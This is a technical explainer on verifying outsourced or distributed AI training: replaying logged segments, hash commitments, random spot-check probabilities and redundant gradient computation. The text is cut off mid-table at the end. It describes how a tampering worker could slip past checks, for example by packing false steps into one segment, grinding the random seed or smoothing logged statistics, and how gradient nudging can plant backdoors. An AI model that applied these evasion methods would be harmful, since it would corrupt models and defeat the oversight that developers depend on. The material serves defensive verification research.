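# Verifying Training Workers by Redundant Recomputation and Spot-Check Replay

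## What can a training worker get wrong, and what does recomputing its work show?

Verifying training workers means checking that the machines training an AI model did the computation its developer asked for. Large models need more computation than one machine can supply, so developers spread a training run over many. *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes runs at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, on around 10,000 graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that do most AI computation). The machines may belong to the developer, a cloud company or strangers who rent them out. Any of them may return a wrong result, which may look normal.

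Here, a *worker* is a machine or group of machines that computes part of a training run for someone else. The most direct way to check its work is for another party, the *verifier*, to redo some of it and compare the results.

### One step on four machines

A model is a long list of numbers, its weights, and training adjusts them little by little. At each step the computer takes a batch of examples, measures how wrong the model's outputs are (the *loss*), and works out the *gradient*: for every weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight rose slightly. Then it moves every weight the other way. Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, write the step in what amounts to this form:

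W_i = W_{i−1} − η · g_{i−1}

Here W is the weights, g is the gradient of the average loss over the batch, and η is the learning rate, a small number that sets how far the weights move. Each step starts from the weights produced by the previous step.

In data-parallel training, every worker holds a full copy of the weights and receives its own share of the batch. Each worker computes a gradient on its share, the workers average their gradients, and each applies the same update to its copy. If the shares are equal in size, the average is the gradient that one machine would compute on the whole batch.

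In a toy example of what can go wrong, four workers train a model with a single weight w, and worker 4 returns a false gradient. The weight is a guess at some quantity, and each worker holds one observed value y. The loss is the squared distance between w and y, so the gradient is 2(w − y). The guess starts at 1, and the learning rate is 0.1.

| | Observation y | True gradient | Gradient returned |
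|---|---|---|---|
| Worker 1 | 3 | −4 | −4 |
| Worker 2 | 3.5 | −5 | −5 |
| Worker 3 | 2.5 | −3 | −3 |
| Worker 4 | 3 | −4 | +20 |
| Average | | −4 | +2 |
| New weight | | 1.4 | 0.8 |

The honest average would have moved the guess from 1 towards 3, but the false entry moves it away from 3. In general, an error of size e from one of n workers shifts the average by e/n. A larger pool therefore dilutes an accidental error but does little against a deliberate one, because the worker can return a bigger number. A worker that knows the other gradients can also choose what the average will be. If worker 4 had known them and returned +12, the average would have been zero and training would have made no progress.

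A less dramatic error is harder to notice. Suppose worker 4 computes nothing and returns 0. The average is then −3 and the new weight is 1.3, so the weight moves in the right direction but only three quarters as far as it should. Nobody watching the loss would suspect a problem. Comparing worker 4's gradient with the others wouldn't reveal it either, since honest gradients also differ when the data differ. To find out that worker 4 should have returned −4, someone has to redo the calculation on worker 4's own observation.

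Comparing the copies of the model afterwards does not help either, because all four workers applied the same bad average and their copies have the same wrong weight. Lei and colleagues make the same point about real clusters, where exchanging results between chips can spread a single corrupted value across the whole run.

### Three kinds of bad worker

How often a worker deviates decides which checks suffice, and that depends on why it deviates.

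Some workers skip work to save money. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud et al., 2025) gives the example of a provider that trains for less time than it claims and returns an approximate result. *OVIG* (Su, Yao et al., 2026) tests subtler shortcuts: dropping part of each batch, reusing stale updates, and computing at lower numerical precision than agreed. The saving is roughly proportional to the work skipped. A provider that cheats on one step in a thousand saves at most 0.1% of its bill, which is hardly worth the risk. A lazy worker therefore has to cheat often, and occasional random checks will soon land on a step where it did. Lower precision is the hard case because the deviation occurs at every step but is small each time, and the verifier must distinguish it from ordinary rounding.

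Other workers have faulty hardware. *TrainSDC* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) defines *silent data corruption* as a hardware fault that produces an incorrect result without triggering any error signal. Lei and colleagues found 18 such incidents in 35 million GPU-hours of production training and traced them to 13 faulty GPUs. That is about one incident per two million GPU-hours, or one every eight days on a run of 10,000 GPUs. The true rate is at least this high, because their detector did not cover every operation.

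Defective chips differ widely in how often they compute wrong answers. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied 23 defective GPUs from ByteDance's clusters by replaying the workloads that had exposed the faults. The error rate ranged from every replay on some chips to one replay in a hundred million. Testing chips before installation is not enough, because about 40 percent of the faults surfaced around a year after deployment.

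For *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025) obtained 15 servers that a cloud company had pulled from service and trained identical models on each of them and on a healthy server. The errors came in bursts. One server made no errors until step 450, after which its weights quickly drifted from the healthy server's. The largest gradient error was 5.1 percent of the size of the true gradient. During pre-training (the long first phase of training), the loss on the bad servers stayed nearly identical to the healthy server's while the weights moved apart.

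Most of the models fine-tuned on bad servers performed about as well as the one fine-tuned on a healthy server. One model had a late spike in its loss and then scored zero on a question-answering test.

A few early spot checks are therefore a poor defence against faulty hardware. Checking has to continue throughout the run and should use a different machine, because a chip that erred once may get the same calculation right on the second try, or wrong in the same way. But such faults tend to recur. Lei and colleagues saw every detected fault recur on the same GPU, seconds to days later, so a verifier who misses the first error may well get another chance to catch the fault.

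Finally, a worker's operator may tamper on purpose, either to ruin the run or to plant a *backdoor*, a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers. Su and colleagues built an attack that nudges gradients in a chosen direction while staying within the limits of the check. It could change selected predictions while leaving overall benchmark scores almost unchanged, so testing the finished model is no substitute for checking how it was trained.

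Such a worker may tamper at only a few steps, or at just one. A verifier who recomputes a random one percent of steps will miss a single false step 99 times in 100. Many training runs limit the size of any one update, which should push a tamperer to spread its influence over more steps, but does not guarantee that it will.

Researchers call a worker *Byzantine* if it may return anything and may collude with others. A scheme that withstands this worst case also withstands lazy workers and broken chips. But it requires the most resources, so a developer who only fears faulty hardware in its own data centre has no reason to use it.

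### Two ways of doing the work again

One family of checks duplicates work during the run. Two or more workers receive the same weights and the same share of the batch, and the verifier compares their gradients before they enter the average. In the toy example, worker 2 would also receive worker 4's observation and would return −4, while worker 4 returns +20. The verifier would detect the mismatch before any weight changes, but it could not tell which worker was wrong, so someone would have to compute the gradient a third time. If workers 2 and 4 collude, both return +20 and the check passes.

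The other family of methods replays work from a log. The best-known version is *proof-of-learning*, introduced by Jia and colleagues. The worker trains as usual but saves the weights at intervals, along with the order of the data and the training settings. Later, the verifier loads one set of saved weights, repeats the logged steps, and checks whether they produce the next saved set. This needs no second worker during the run, so it suits a developer who hands the entire job to one provider, and the verifier can choose how much to repeat. The drawback is that the verifier may find a false stretch long after it was logged, and the developer then has to go back because all later training rests on it.

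Either way, the verifier needs honest machines to agree with each other, exactly or nearly, and GPUs do not do this by default.

### Checkpoints, hashes and commitments

The saved copies are *checkpoints*, and the steps between two successive checkpoints form a *segment*. A checkpoint has to hold the optimizer state as well as the weights. Most large models are trained with an optimizer such as Adam, which uses running averages of past gradients to compute each update, and a verifier who started without those averages would compute different weights from an honest worker's. Arun and colleagues note that Adam's optimizer state is twice the size of the weights.

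Checkpoints are large files. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang) puts the weights of a 405-billion-parameter model at about 810 gigabytes. Adding optimizer state at the same precision would bring a single checkpoint to about 2.4 terabytes.

A worker can use a *hash function* to avoid sending many of those files to a verifier just in case. The function turns a file of any length into a short string, which is 256 bits long in the widely used SHA-256. Changing one bit of the file produces an unrelated string, and nobody knows a practical way to construct two files with the same hash. Arun and colleagues hashed the weights and optimizer state of an 8-billion-parameter model in around 15 seconds on an Apple M3 processor.

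A *Merkle tree* extends this to a whole collection of files. Take four checkpoints C1 to C4 with hashes h1 to h4, and write ‖ for joining two strings end to end:

- h12 = H(h1 ‖ h2)
- h34 = H(h3 ‖ h4)
- root = H(h12 ‖ h34)

The root alone commits the worker to all four checkpoints. To show that C3 is one of them, the worker sends C3, h4 and h12, and the verifier recomputes the root from them. The number of extra hashes grows with the logarithm of the collection's size, so a worker needs only about 20 hashes to prove that a batch belongs to a list of a million.

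Publishing the root is a *commitment*, because the worker can no longer alter any entry without changing the root. In the scheme of Su and colleagues, the provider commits to its whole record before a random draw picks the segments for replay. If the draw came first, a worker that had skipped most of the training could compute just the chosen segments honestly and write them into the log. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues also propose that the trainer commit to the dataset, the starting weights and the model's architecture before training begins, so that the instructions are fixed as well as the results.

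A worker can commit to a false log as easily as to an honest one. The commitment makes the log permanent, but only recomputing the work can show whether it is true.

### What a match proves

If the verifier replays a segment and gets the checkpoint the worker reported, then the declared code, run on the declared data from the declared starting point, does lead to that result. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), re-running parts of a training run can verify practically all of its properties, including the architecture, the data and the training settings. A worker that dropped examples or changed the learning rate within the replayed segment would fail this check.

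A matching result does not show that the worker did the computation. In a duplication scheme, a worker can pass by copying its partner's gradient, unless the scheme hides both answers until both are submitted.

Recomputation also doesn't show whether the declared computation was any good. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025), a study of how states might check each other's AI projects, describes a provider whose "training" code reads finished weights out of the data file and writes them over the model. Replay would reproduce those weights exactly, so the check would pass. The paper proposes restricting the code so that every update is the old weights plus a simple function of the gradients, and letting the verifier calculate those gradients with its own software.

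Recomputation doesn't detect poisoned data either. If a worker trains faithfully on examples designed to teach a backdoor, the model will have the backdoor and the training log will show no errors. Someone has to inspect the data separately, for instance by tracing where samples came from or having another model read them.

Baker and colleagues also warn of logs that join segments from different training runs as if they were one run. Such a log is false only at the joins, which random sampling will rarely check, so they favour supplementing sampling with tests that need little compute and can be run on every segment.

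A mismatch also needs interpretation. Lei and colleagues traced one of their alarms to a bug in the training software, which had read invalid input and then written outside its own memory. The bug came to light because its behavior varied between runs. Recomputation can't detect a bug that produces the same wrong answer every time.

### The price of checking everything

A verifier who repeats the whole run performs every operation a second time, an overhead of 100 percent. *SpareTrain*, by Park, Kim and colleagues, executes each operation twice with only 3 to 14 percent overhead, by using idle GPU time and the recomputation that training already does to save memory. However, it is designed to detect faulty hardware, and a dishonest operator who controls the machines could falsify both executions.

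A worker can instead attach a cryptographic proof that it computed correctly. Anyone can check the proof quickly, but producing it is slow. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, report that proving a single step of low-rank fine-tuning takes two to four minutes for models of 3 to 13 billion parameters, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. Low-rank fine-tuning adjusts only a small add-on to the model. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, judge that proving full training takes too much computation to be practical for large models, and they certify only how the finished checkpoint performs.

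Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues are more hopeful and estimate that a working prototype with single-digit-percent overhead for the trainer is about 36 months away. Their design keeps overhead low by proving only a random sample of the committed computations.

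## How likely is a random check to catch a worker that tampers?

A verifier who recomputes one percent of a run uses one percent more compute and leaves the other 99 percent unchecked. How much tampering goes undetected depends mainly on how many steps the worker tampered with and how it arranged them.

Suppose the verifier decides about each step separately and recomputes it with probability q, the *check rate*. It then misses any one tampered step with probability 1 − q. To miss the worker altogether it has to miss all m tampered steps, and since the decisions are independent, the probabilities multiply to (1 − q)^m. The chance of catching the worker is the remainder:

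P = 1 − (1 − q)^m

This takes for granted that recomputing a tampered step always exposes it and that honest steps always pass. With a check rate of 1 percent, the formula gives:

| Tampered steps (m) | Chance of catching the worker |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% |
| 100 | 63.4% |
| 500 | 99.3% |

A verifier who wants a particular chance P of success can solve for the check rate instead, which gives q = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/m):

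| Tampered steps (m) | q for a 50% chance | q for a 90% chance | q for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.7% | 20.6% | 36.9% |
| 100 | 0.69% | 2.3% | 4.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.07% | 0.23% | 0.46% |

When the check rate q is small, a 99 percent chance of catching the tampering requires q to be about 4.6/m, where m is the number of tampered steps. At that rate, the verifier's sample contains about 4.6 tampered steps on average.

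For a lazy worker, the share of false steps is a more useful measure than their number. If a share x of the steps is false, each random draw hits a false step with probability x, and c draws all miss with probability (1 − x)^c. To have a 99 percent chance of catching a worker that skips 10 percent of its steps, the verifier therefore needs 44 draws, whether the run has ten thousand steps or ten million. But if a saboteur needs to tamper with only ten steps in a run of ten million, the verifier would have to recompute about 3.7 million steps to have the same chance.

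Many verifiers fix the number of draws in advance and never draw the same step twice. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *ReplayAudit*, a system for checking outsourced fine-tuning, give the exact probability for that case. With N steps in the run and c draws, it is

P = 1 − C(N − m, c) / C(N, c)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. For ten draws from 200 steps, the chance is 5.0 percent with one tampered step, 22.8 percent with five and 40.9 percent with ten. Independent checks at a rate of 5 percent give 5.0, 22.6 and 40.1 percent, so the simpler formula is close enough for most purposes.

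In both formulas, m counts only the steps at which the worker deviated, although the deviation affects every later step. In the four-worker example, the false gradient moved the weight to 0.8 instead of 1.4. If every worker is honest at the next step, the average gradient is −4.4 and the weight moves to 1.24. A verifier who starts from the logged 0.8 also gets 1.24, so the step passes. If a worker submits one false step in a run of 100,000, the verifier can therefore catch it only by checking that step, however far the weights have drifted by the end.

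If the verifier checks during the run at a rate of q and the worker keeps tampering, the verifier first catches it after an average of 1/q tampered steps. At a check rate of 1 percent, that average is 100 steps, but the number varies widely. Half the time the verifier catches the worker within 69 tampered steps, but one time in a hundred the worker gets through 458 unnoticed.

### Tampering packed into one segment

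A verifier who replays from checkpoints usually draws whole segments, so all the tampering inside one segment gives the verifier a single chance to catch it, not a separate chance for each step as assumed so far. If the m tampered steps fall in j different segments, the probability of a catch is 1 − (1 − q)^j. The worker saves the checkpoints itself, so it knows where the segments begin and end and can fit the m steps into as few as m/k segments, rounded up.

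Take 500 tampered steps in a row and a verifier who replays 1 percent of all segments:

| Segment length (k) | Segments affected | Chance of catching the worker |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 99.3% |
| 10 | 50 | 39.5% |
| 100 | 5 | 4.9% |
| 500 | 1 | 1% |

The verifier does the same amount of recomputation in every row, but shorter segments require more storage. A run of 100,000 steps has 200 checkpoints if the segments are 500 steps long and 10,000 if they are ten steps long. At 2.4 terabytes per checkpoint, the figure for a 405-billion-parameter model, the checkpoints take up about half a petabyte in the first case and 24 petabytes in the second.

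Packing barely helps a lazy worker, since skipping one 500-step segment saves only half a percent of the run's work, and skipping many segments restores the checker's favourable odds of catching it. It mainly helps a saboteur who can do the damage in one short burst.

ReplayAudit combines the two methods. The verifier draws individual steps, restores the nearest checkpoint before each one, and replays from there to the drawn step, checking every step it replays. Xia and colleagues calculated the chance of catching a skipped update in 200-step runs with a checkpoint every five steps and five skipped updates. With ten uniform draws, the verifier has a 22.8 percent chance of drawing at least one skipped update, but a 55 percent chance of replaying at least one.

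The improvement comes from replaying more steps. Each draw replays three steps on average, so ten draws replay about 30 steps, or 15 percent of the run. Independent checks at that rate would catch a worker that tampers with five steps 56 percent of the time. A worker can still lower its risk by tampering only with steps at the very end of segments, because the verifier checks such a step only if it draws that exact step. The chance of catching that worker is 22.8 percent instead of 55 percent. Always replaying to the end of the segment would remove this weakness but require more replay.

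### Drawing after the commitment

These probabilities hold only if the worker can't tell which steps the verifier will pick, so the worker commits to its whole record before the draw. The source of the randomness matters for the same reason.

One convenient seed for the draw is a hash of the worker's commitment to its record, because anyone can then confirm the selection. But the worker can compute that hash too. It can keep changing an irrelevant entry in the record until the resulting seed selects none of the tampered steps. With 500 tampered steps and a check rate of 1 percent, about one attempt in 150 succeeds, and each attempt takes little computation beyond hashing.

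Su and colleagues therefore compute the seed from the commitments and a public random value that appears only later, such as the hash of a later block in a blockchain. The ReplayAudit design uses drand, a public service that emits random values at regular intervals. Its seed combines the final hash of the worker's record with the first drand value to appear after the worker seals that record. Xia and colleagues also require that the worker be unable to prepare several sealed records and choose between them after seeing the random value.

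A verifier can instead draw the random checks in private, as the ReplayAudit prototype does. This hides the selection from the worker just as well, but outsiders can't tell whether the verifier favored a particular worker.

A worker who learns that a false segment has been selected for checking may also claim to have lost the files. ReplayAudit treats a missing file as a failed check. Any scheme of this kind has to do the same, because otherwise claiming to have lost files would be the easiest way to cheat.

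### Spot-checks in volunteer computing

Random checks on strangers' machines are older than large neural networks. Around 2000, projects such as SETI@home, which searched radio telescope data for signs of alien life, sent pieces of a large computation to hundreds of thousands of home computers. The New York Times reported that some participants falsified their results. Philippe Golle, then a doctoral student at Stanford, told the newspaper that a single skilled or lucky hacker could ruin such a computation.

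Golle and Mironov (2001), in *Uncheatable Distributed Computations*, proposed planting test questions, which they called *ringers*. Their method suits searches in which each participant tries every input in its share and reports any that produces a target output. The supervisor secretly picks a few inputs from that share, computes their outputs and adds those outputs to the targets. A participant can report the planted inputs only by trying them. A participant that skips a random fraction x of its inputs finds all r ringers with probability (1 − x)^r, the same expression as before. The participant must not know r, or it could stop after finding the last ringer.

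Precomputed answers are hard to use in training. To know the right gradient for step 5,000 in advance, the verifier would need the weights from step 4,999, which nobody has until the run reaches that step. So the verifier has to recompute alongside the worker or afterwards. Du, Jia and colleagues (2004) came closer to today's schemes in *Uncheatable grid computing*, where the participant commits to all its results in a Merkle tree before the supervisor chooses a random sample to recompute.

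*Volunteer Computing*, Sarmenta's 2001 doctoral thesis at MIT, describes a server that tests workers at random with probability q, using jobs whose answers it knows. When a worker fails, the server bans it, discards everything it has submitted, and has others redo the work. The whole computation takes 1/(1 − q) times as long, which is 1.11 times at a check rate of 10 percent, compared with at least twice as long when two workers do every job. The test jobs have to vary, because a saboteur who sees the same job twice can learn to recognise it and answer that one honestly.

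A saboteur in this system faces a trade-off. If it falsifies a share s of its n jobs, it escapes with probability (1 − qs)^n, so greater ambition means more damage if it survives and a smaller chance of surviving. The most damaging choice is close to s = 1/(qn), at which the saboteur expects to meet one check on a false result and escapes about 37 percent of the time (1/e, where e ≈ 2.718). If a fraction b of the workers are saboteurs, the share of wrong results that survive is at most roughly

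(1 / (q·n·e)) · b / (1 − b)

With 20 percent saboteurs, 50 jobs per worker and a check rate of 10 percent, this comes to 1.8 percent, compared with 20 percent without checks.

The bound depends heavily on the ban. If a saboteur can leave after l jobs and rejoin under a new name, the bound becomes roughly b/(ql). With l = 10 and the other numbers unchanged, the bound is 20 percent, no better than having no checks. A market for rented training machines has the same weakness unless joining costs something, such as a deposit that workers lose if they are caught cheating.

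The thesis also introduced a form of reputation, in which the server estimates the probability that each result is correct from the number of checks its worker has passed and the number of other workers who agree with the result. The server has the job repeated until the estimate crosses a threshold. Sarmenta simulated 200 workers, up to 20 percent of them saboteurs, in *Studying Sabotage-Tolerance Mechanisms through Web-based Parallel Parametric Analysis and Monte Carlo Simulation*. Reducing the error rate to one in a million took about three times the original work, while majority voting alone would have taken more than 32 times.

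In those simulations, each saboteur cheated at a constant rate, so its past behaviour predicted its future behaviour. But someone who wants to plant a backdoor could work honestly for weeks, build up a good score and then tamper once.

### Rolling back after a catch

Discarding the culprit's results was enough for Sarmenta because the jobs within a batch were independent. Errors matter far more when later batches build on earlier ones. In an example from the thesis, a single wrong result in ten batches of 100 jobs spoils the whole computation, so keeping that risk under 1 percent requires an error rate of at most one in 100,000. Training is an extreme case because every step starts from the weights that the previous step produced.

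After a failed check, the verifier therefore knows that it has to go back, but not how far. The step it caught is probably not the first false one. If the worker tampered with every step and the verifier checks 1 percent of them, an average of 99 false steps will have gone unchecked before the first is caught. Passed checks on earlier segments don't show that the weights were uncorrupted at those points, because an honest segment passes even when it starts from corrupted weights. The verifier has to replay the log in order until it finds the first false segment, or return to a checkpoint whose entire history it has already replayed.

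Checking during the run limits how much training has to be discarded. If a worker tampers with every tenth step and the verifier recomputes a random 1 percent of steps as they arrive, the first catch comes after about 1,000 steps on average. A verifier who waits until the end of a 100,000-step run might have to throw away nearly all of it.

In *Randomized Reactive Redundancy for Byzantine Fault-Tolerance in Parallelized Learning*, Gupta and Vaidya (2019) disagree that a rollback is necessary. In their scheme, a central server checks whole iterations at random and expels workers that sent faulty updates, but it may leave those updates in place. They reason that gradient descent reaches a minimum of the loss from any starting point, so past errors only delay convergence.

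That argument is fair for occasional hardware faults early in a long run, but weaker against sabotage. A run stops after a finite number of steps, and a large model can reach a low loss with or without a backdoor, so honest training on ordinary data is not guaranteed to remove one.

### Trying the formula on language models

In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) built a checker that runs alongside the training program and recomputes a random 1 percent of updates. For each update, it records a hash of the data and short fingerprints of the weights and optimizer state before and after the update, and only then decides at random whether to recompute it. The checker keeps a copy of the earlier weights until that decision, so every segment is one step long and a worker gains nothing by grouping its tampered updates together.

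Liu and Sharma substituted, added and removed training sequences and found that detection rates matched the theoretical predictions almost exactly. The checker almost always detected amounts of bad data that other researchers had found were enough to poison a model. They tested models of 100 million to 2 billion parameters, and on the largest the checker increased training time by at most 19 percent and memory use by at most 11 percent. Recomputing 1 percent of the updates should add only about 1 percent to training time, so most of the extra time presumably goes into recording every update.

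The tested attacks were spread evenly over the run, which favors random sampling. The practical version also chooses its random samples on the trainer's machine, inside an obfuscated program, so the percentages hold only as long as the trainer can't reverse-engineer that program and predict the samples.

### SciCheck

*SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) tested random checks against workers that invent part of a training run. One scientist trains a model and another verifies it. The models are tiny by current standards, with 100,000 to 500,000 parameters, so the team could check 2,700 training runs. One model classified particle-physics events, another told cats from dogs, and the third was an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and reconstruct its input, here handwritten digits.

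The verifying scientist trains a reference model and compares its gradient statistics, batch by batch, with those the other scientist reports. The verifier also draws ten 50-step segments from the submitted log and replays them, which covers 1.5 to 12 percent of a run, depending on the model. A segment fails if the replay ends too far from the logged weights, relative to how far the weights moved.

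Some of the simulated cheats flipped the signs of random gradient entries or corrupted part of the training data. All of these runs failed the replay, even at the mildest setting, because both attacks affect every segment. Other cheats stopped training early and made up the rest of the log. For those, the prediction is that at most (1 − x)^10 will pass, where x is the share of the run that the cheat invented:

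| Share invented | Predicted to pass, at most | Passed, across the three kinds of model |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35% | 31–49% |
| 30% | 3% | 2–4% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 0% |

The 49 percent comes from the cat-and-dog network, where 22 of the 45 runs with a tenth invented went undetected. In 21 of them, none of the ten draws landed on an invented segment. The exact probability of this was 30 percent per run, so the draws were unusually unlucky. In the remaining run, the verifier drew the one segment that contained the point where training stopped. The formula doesn't account for what happened next: because the segment's first 35 steps were genuine, its error fell just within the tolerance that the verifier allowed for rounding.

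Ten draws are too few to reliably catch a worker that fabricates only a tenth of the run. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that 29 draws would catch 95 percent of such workers and take one to four seconds to replay. Ten draws catch tampering confined to a single segment only 1.5 to 12 percent of the time.

SciCheck also cuts checkpoint storage by a factor of 5 to 17 compared with keeping every checkpoint. At the end of each *epoch* (one pass through the training data), the scientist publishes a Merkle root of that epoch's checkpoints on a shared ledger. A random value that appears afterwards decides which segments of the epoch the verifier will replay, and the scientist deletes the checkpoints for the other segments.

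Nguyen and colleagues point out a serious weakness in this arrangement. The number of draws is fixed and the scientist sees each one, so after the tenth the scientist can invent the rest of the run without being checked. If the ten draws are scattered at random over 25 epochs, nearly two epochs remain after the last draw on average. A participant who has found the last ringer has the same opportunity to cheat. They propose deciding whether to check each segment independently, with a fixed probability, so that the scientist can't learn anything about future draws from past ones. The verifier then no longer knows in advance exactly how many segments it will have to replay.

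The experiments had no working ledger and made all the draws at the start of each run. This did not matter for the cheats in the study, which ignored the draws, but it means nobody has yet tested the remedy against a cheat that adapts.

The gradient statistics failed to expose invented logs. The simulated cheat copied statistics from its own last epoch of genuine training and added a little noise. Nguyen and colleagues tried three anomaly detectors. Given a random invented run and a random honest one, each detector rated the invented run as more suspicious at most 56 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The statistics did expose strong sign flips, but only if the scientist reported the statistics truthfully, and a cheat could instead submit figures from a separate honest run.

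Verification took 1.5 to 2.3 times as long as training the model again, mostly because of the reference run. For the physics classifier with 300,000 parameters, retraining took 24.8 seconds and verification took 51.6, of which the ten replays took 0.38. Training a new model from a different random start would not have shown whether the worker tampered, since two honest runs end with different weights. The replays alone performed as well as the full system on two of the models and slightly better on the third. The reference run was also used to set the tolerance for rounding, but a few honestly computed segments would probably have been enough to set it.

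### Aiming the checks

Statistics might help the verifier choose which steps to check, even if they can't prove that a run is false. ReplayAudit ranks the logged steps by how unusual their loss changes and update sizes are. It draws about 80 percent of its samples from the top 15 percent of that ranking and the rest from the other steps.

Xia and colleagues tested this on 200-step fine-tuning runs of a 7-billion-parameter model with five tampered steps each. When the worker quadrupled the learning rate at those steps, three of the five were in the top group every time. The verifier then needed 19 draws for a 90 percent chance of picking a tampered step, compared with 74 under uniform sampling. When the worker skipped updates instead, none of the tampered steps were in the top group in two of three runs, and the verifier needed 92 draws.

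The effect on audit time was similar. On a 1.5-billion-parameter model, aimed checks took 49 to 67 percent less time than uniform ones against the altered learning rates, but 38 percent more time against skipped updates. The experimenters set the number of draws using their knowledge of which steps were false, which a real verifier would not have.

The worker also writes the log that the ranking depends on. If it smooths the reported numbers so that its false steps look ordinary, only the fifth of the draws made without the ranking can find them. This in effect cuts the verifier's check rate by 80 percent.

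## What does it cost to give the same gradients to several workers?

A developer without spare trusted machines can have the workers check each other by assigning the same gradient to several of them. This can keep false gradients out of the model entirely, but the computation required rises with the number of workers that might collude.

If up to f workers are Byzantine, the developer needs f + 1 copies of every gradient to be sure of detecting a false one. With only f copies, colluders could supply all of them. Correcting the gradient by majority vote takes 2f + 1 copies, so that honest copies always outnumber false ones.

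### One bad worker among three

Three workers, one of which may be bad, share three of the observations from the toy example (3, 3.5 and 2.5, with the weight at 1). Each worker handles two observations instead of one, so two workers compute each gradient. Worker 3 returns a false gradient for the first observation.

| Observation | First copy | Second copy | Third copy, if needed |
|---|---|---|---|
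| 3 | Worker 1: −4 | Worker 3: +20 | Worker 2: −4 |
| 3.5 | Worker 1: −5 | Worker 2: −5 | |
| 2.5 | Worker 2: −3 | Worker 3: −3 | |

The server that coordinates the workers receives −4 and +20 for the same gradient and can't determine which is false. It requests a third copy from worker 2, which shows both the right gradient and which worker sent the false one. Without checks, the workers would have computed three gradients. Detection takes six, an overhead of 100 percent, and correcting this error takes a seventh. Collecting three copies of every gradient from the start takes nine, an overhead of 200 percent, but avoids a second round.

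Sending two gradients per worker also doubles the network traffic, and Gupta and Vaidya give a way around that. Write g1, g2 and g3 for the three gradients. Worker 1 sends g1 + 2·g2, worker 2 sends −g2 + g3, and worker 3 sends −g1 − 2·g3. Here the honest messages are −14, 2 and 10. Any two of them are enough to work out the sum of all three gradients:

- message 1 + message 2 = −12
- −(message 2 + message 3) = −12
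- (message 1 − message 3) / 2 = −12

If worker 3 sends 20 instead of 10, the three results are −12, −22 and −17. Because they differ, the server can detect that a worker sent a wrong value, but it again needs more copies to identify which one.

*DRACO* (2018) collects all 2f + 1 copies at once. Chen, Wang and colleagues prove that a server needs at least this many to recover the exact sum of the gradients from a single round of messages. With only 2f copies, f honest workers could return one value while f dishonest workers agree on another. The server would receive the same messages if the two groups swapped roles, so it could not tell which value was correct.

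In the simpler version of DRACO, the server divides the workers into groups of 2f + 1, gives everyone in a group the same data, and takes the majority answer from each group. The trained model is then identical to the one that honest workers would have produced. Chen and colleagues tested the scheme on 45 rented machines, of which up to five sent hugely distorted gradients. The table gives the seconds per step for ResNet-152, a large image classifier, with five bad workers and therefore 11 copies:

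| | Computing gradients | Communication | Encoding and decoding | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 1.6 | 28.0 | 0.1 | 29.7 |
| DRACO | 20.8 | 39.4 | 8.0 | 68.2 |
| Geometric median | 1.7 | 39.7 | 212.3 | 253.8 |

The geometric median averages gradients in a way that limits the influence of outliers. The server looks for the point with the smallest total distance to all the gradients. This needs no extra copies, but finding the point took the server longer than everything else combined.

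DRACO multiplied the computation by nearly 13 but made each step only 2.3 times as long, because the machines spent most of their time waiting for the network. On a cluster that keeps its processors busy, computing each gradient 11 times would take close to 11 times as long.

### Extra copies only when they are needed

Most of DRACO's copies are wasted when nobody is lying. Gupta and Vaidya's *reactive redundancy* avoids much of the waste by asking for the last f copies only after a disagreement. Their randomized version also skips the comparison at most steps:

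1. The workers compute one copy of each gradient, as in ordinary training.
2. After receiving the gradients, the server decides with probability q to check the step. Otherwise it updates the weights at once.
3. In a checked step, f more workers compute each gradient, which makes f + 1 copies.
4. If the copies of a gradient disagree, another f workers compute it, and the majority among the 2f + 1 copies shows who lied.
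5. The server expels the liars and lowers f accordingly.

Suppose a bad worker tampers at each step with probability p, independently of the other steps. The server exposes it at any given step with probability qp, so its chance of remaining unidentified after t steps is at most

(1 − qp)^t

The sampling formula from the previous section also applies to a worker that tampers occasionally. With a 5 percent check rate, a worker that tampers at one step in ten has a 61 percent chance of going undetected after 100 steps, 8 percent after 500 and 0.7 percent after 1,000.

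Gupta and Vaidya measure cost by *computation efficiency*, the number of gradients used in the update divided by the number computed. An unchecked step has an efficiency of 1 and a checked one, at worst, of 1/(2f + 1). The expected efficiency is therefore at least

(1 − q) · 1 + q · 1/(2f + 1) = 1 − q · 2f/(2f + 1)

With three possible bad workers and a check rate of 5 percent, the average efficiency is 95.7 percent. This figure understates the extra computation because it averages efficiency across steps without accounting for how much more work the checked steps take. In 100 steps the server checks about five, and each of those may take seven times the usual computation. The total is then 95 + 35 = 130 steps' worth of work for 100 updates, an overhead of 30 percent.

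The overhead is at most 2fq. Over a long run it should be closer to fq, or 15 percent here, because each disagreement exposes at least one liar, so there can be at most f disagreements. If the server recomputed the gradients itself, it would need only one trusted copy, and the overhead would fall to q. Gupta and Vaidya mention this option, but a single server would take a long time to repeat the work of a large pool.

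The price of skipping checks is that some false gradients reach the model. If all f bad workers are still in the pool, the probability that a given step applies at least one false gradient is

(1 − (1 − p)^f) · (1 − q)

With the same numbers (f = 3, p = 10 percent, q = 5 percent), about 26 percent of updates contain a false gradient until the server catches a dishonest worker. An average of 19 such updates reach the model before the first catch. Doubling the check rate cuts that average to 9 but doubles the overhead.

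Gupta and Vaidya propose to adjust the check rate during training. At each step the server chooses the q that minimises

(1 − λ) · (1 − expected efficiency)² + λ · (probability of a faulty update)²

where λ = 1 − e^(−loss). A high loss makes λ nearly 1, so avoiding faulty updates takes priority, and a low loss shifts the priority to saving computation. Solving for q with f = 3 and p = 10 percent gives these check rates:

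| Loss | Check rate |
|---|---|
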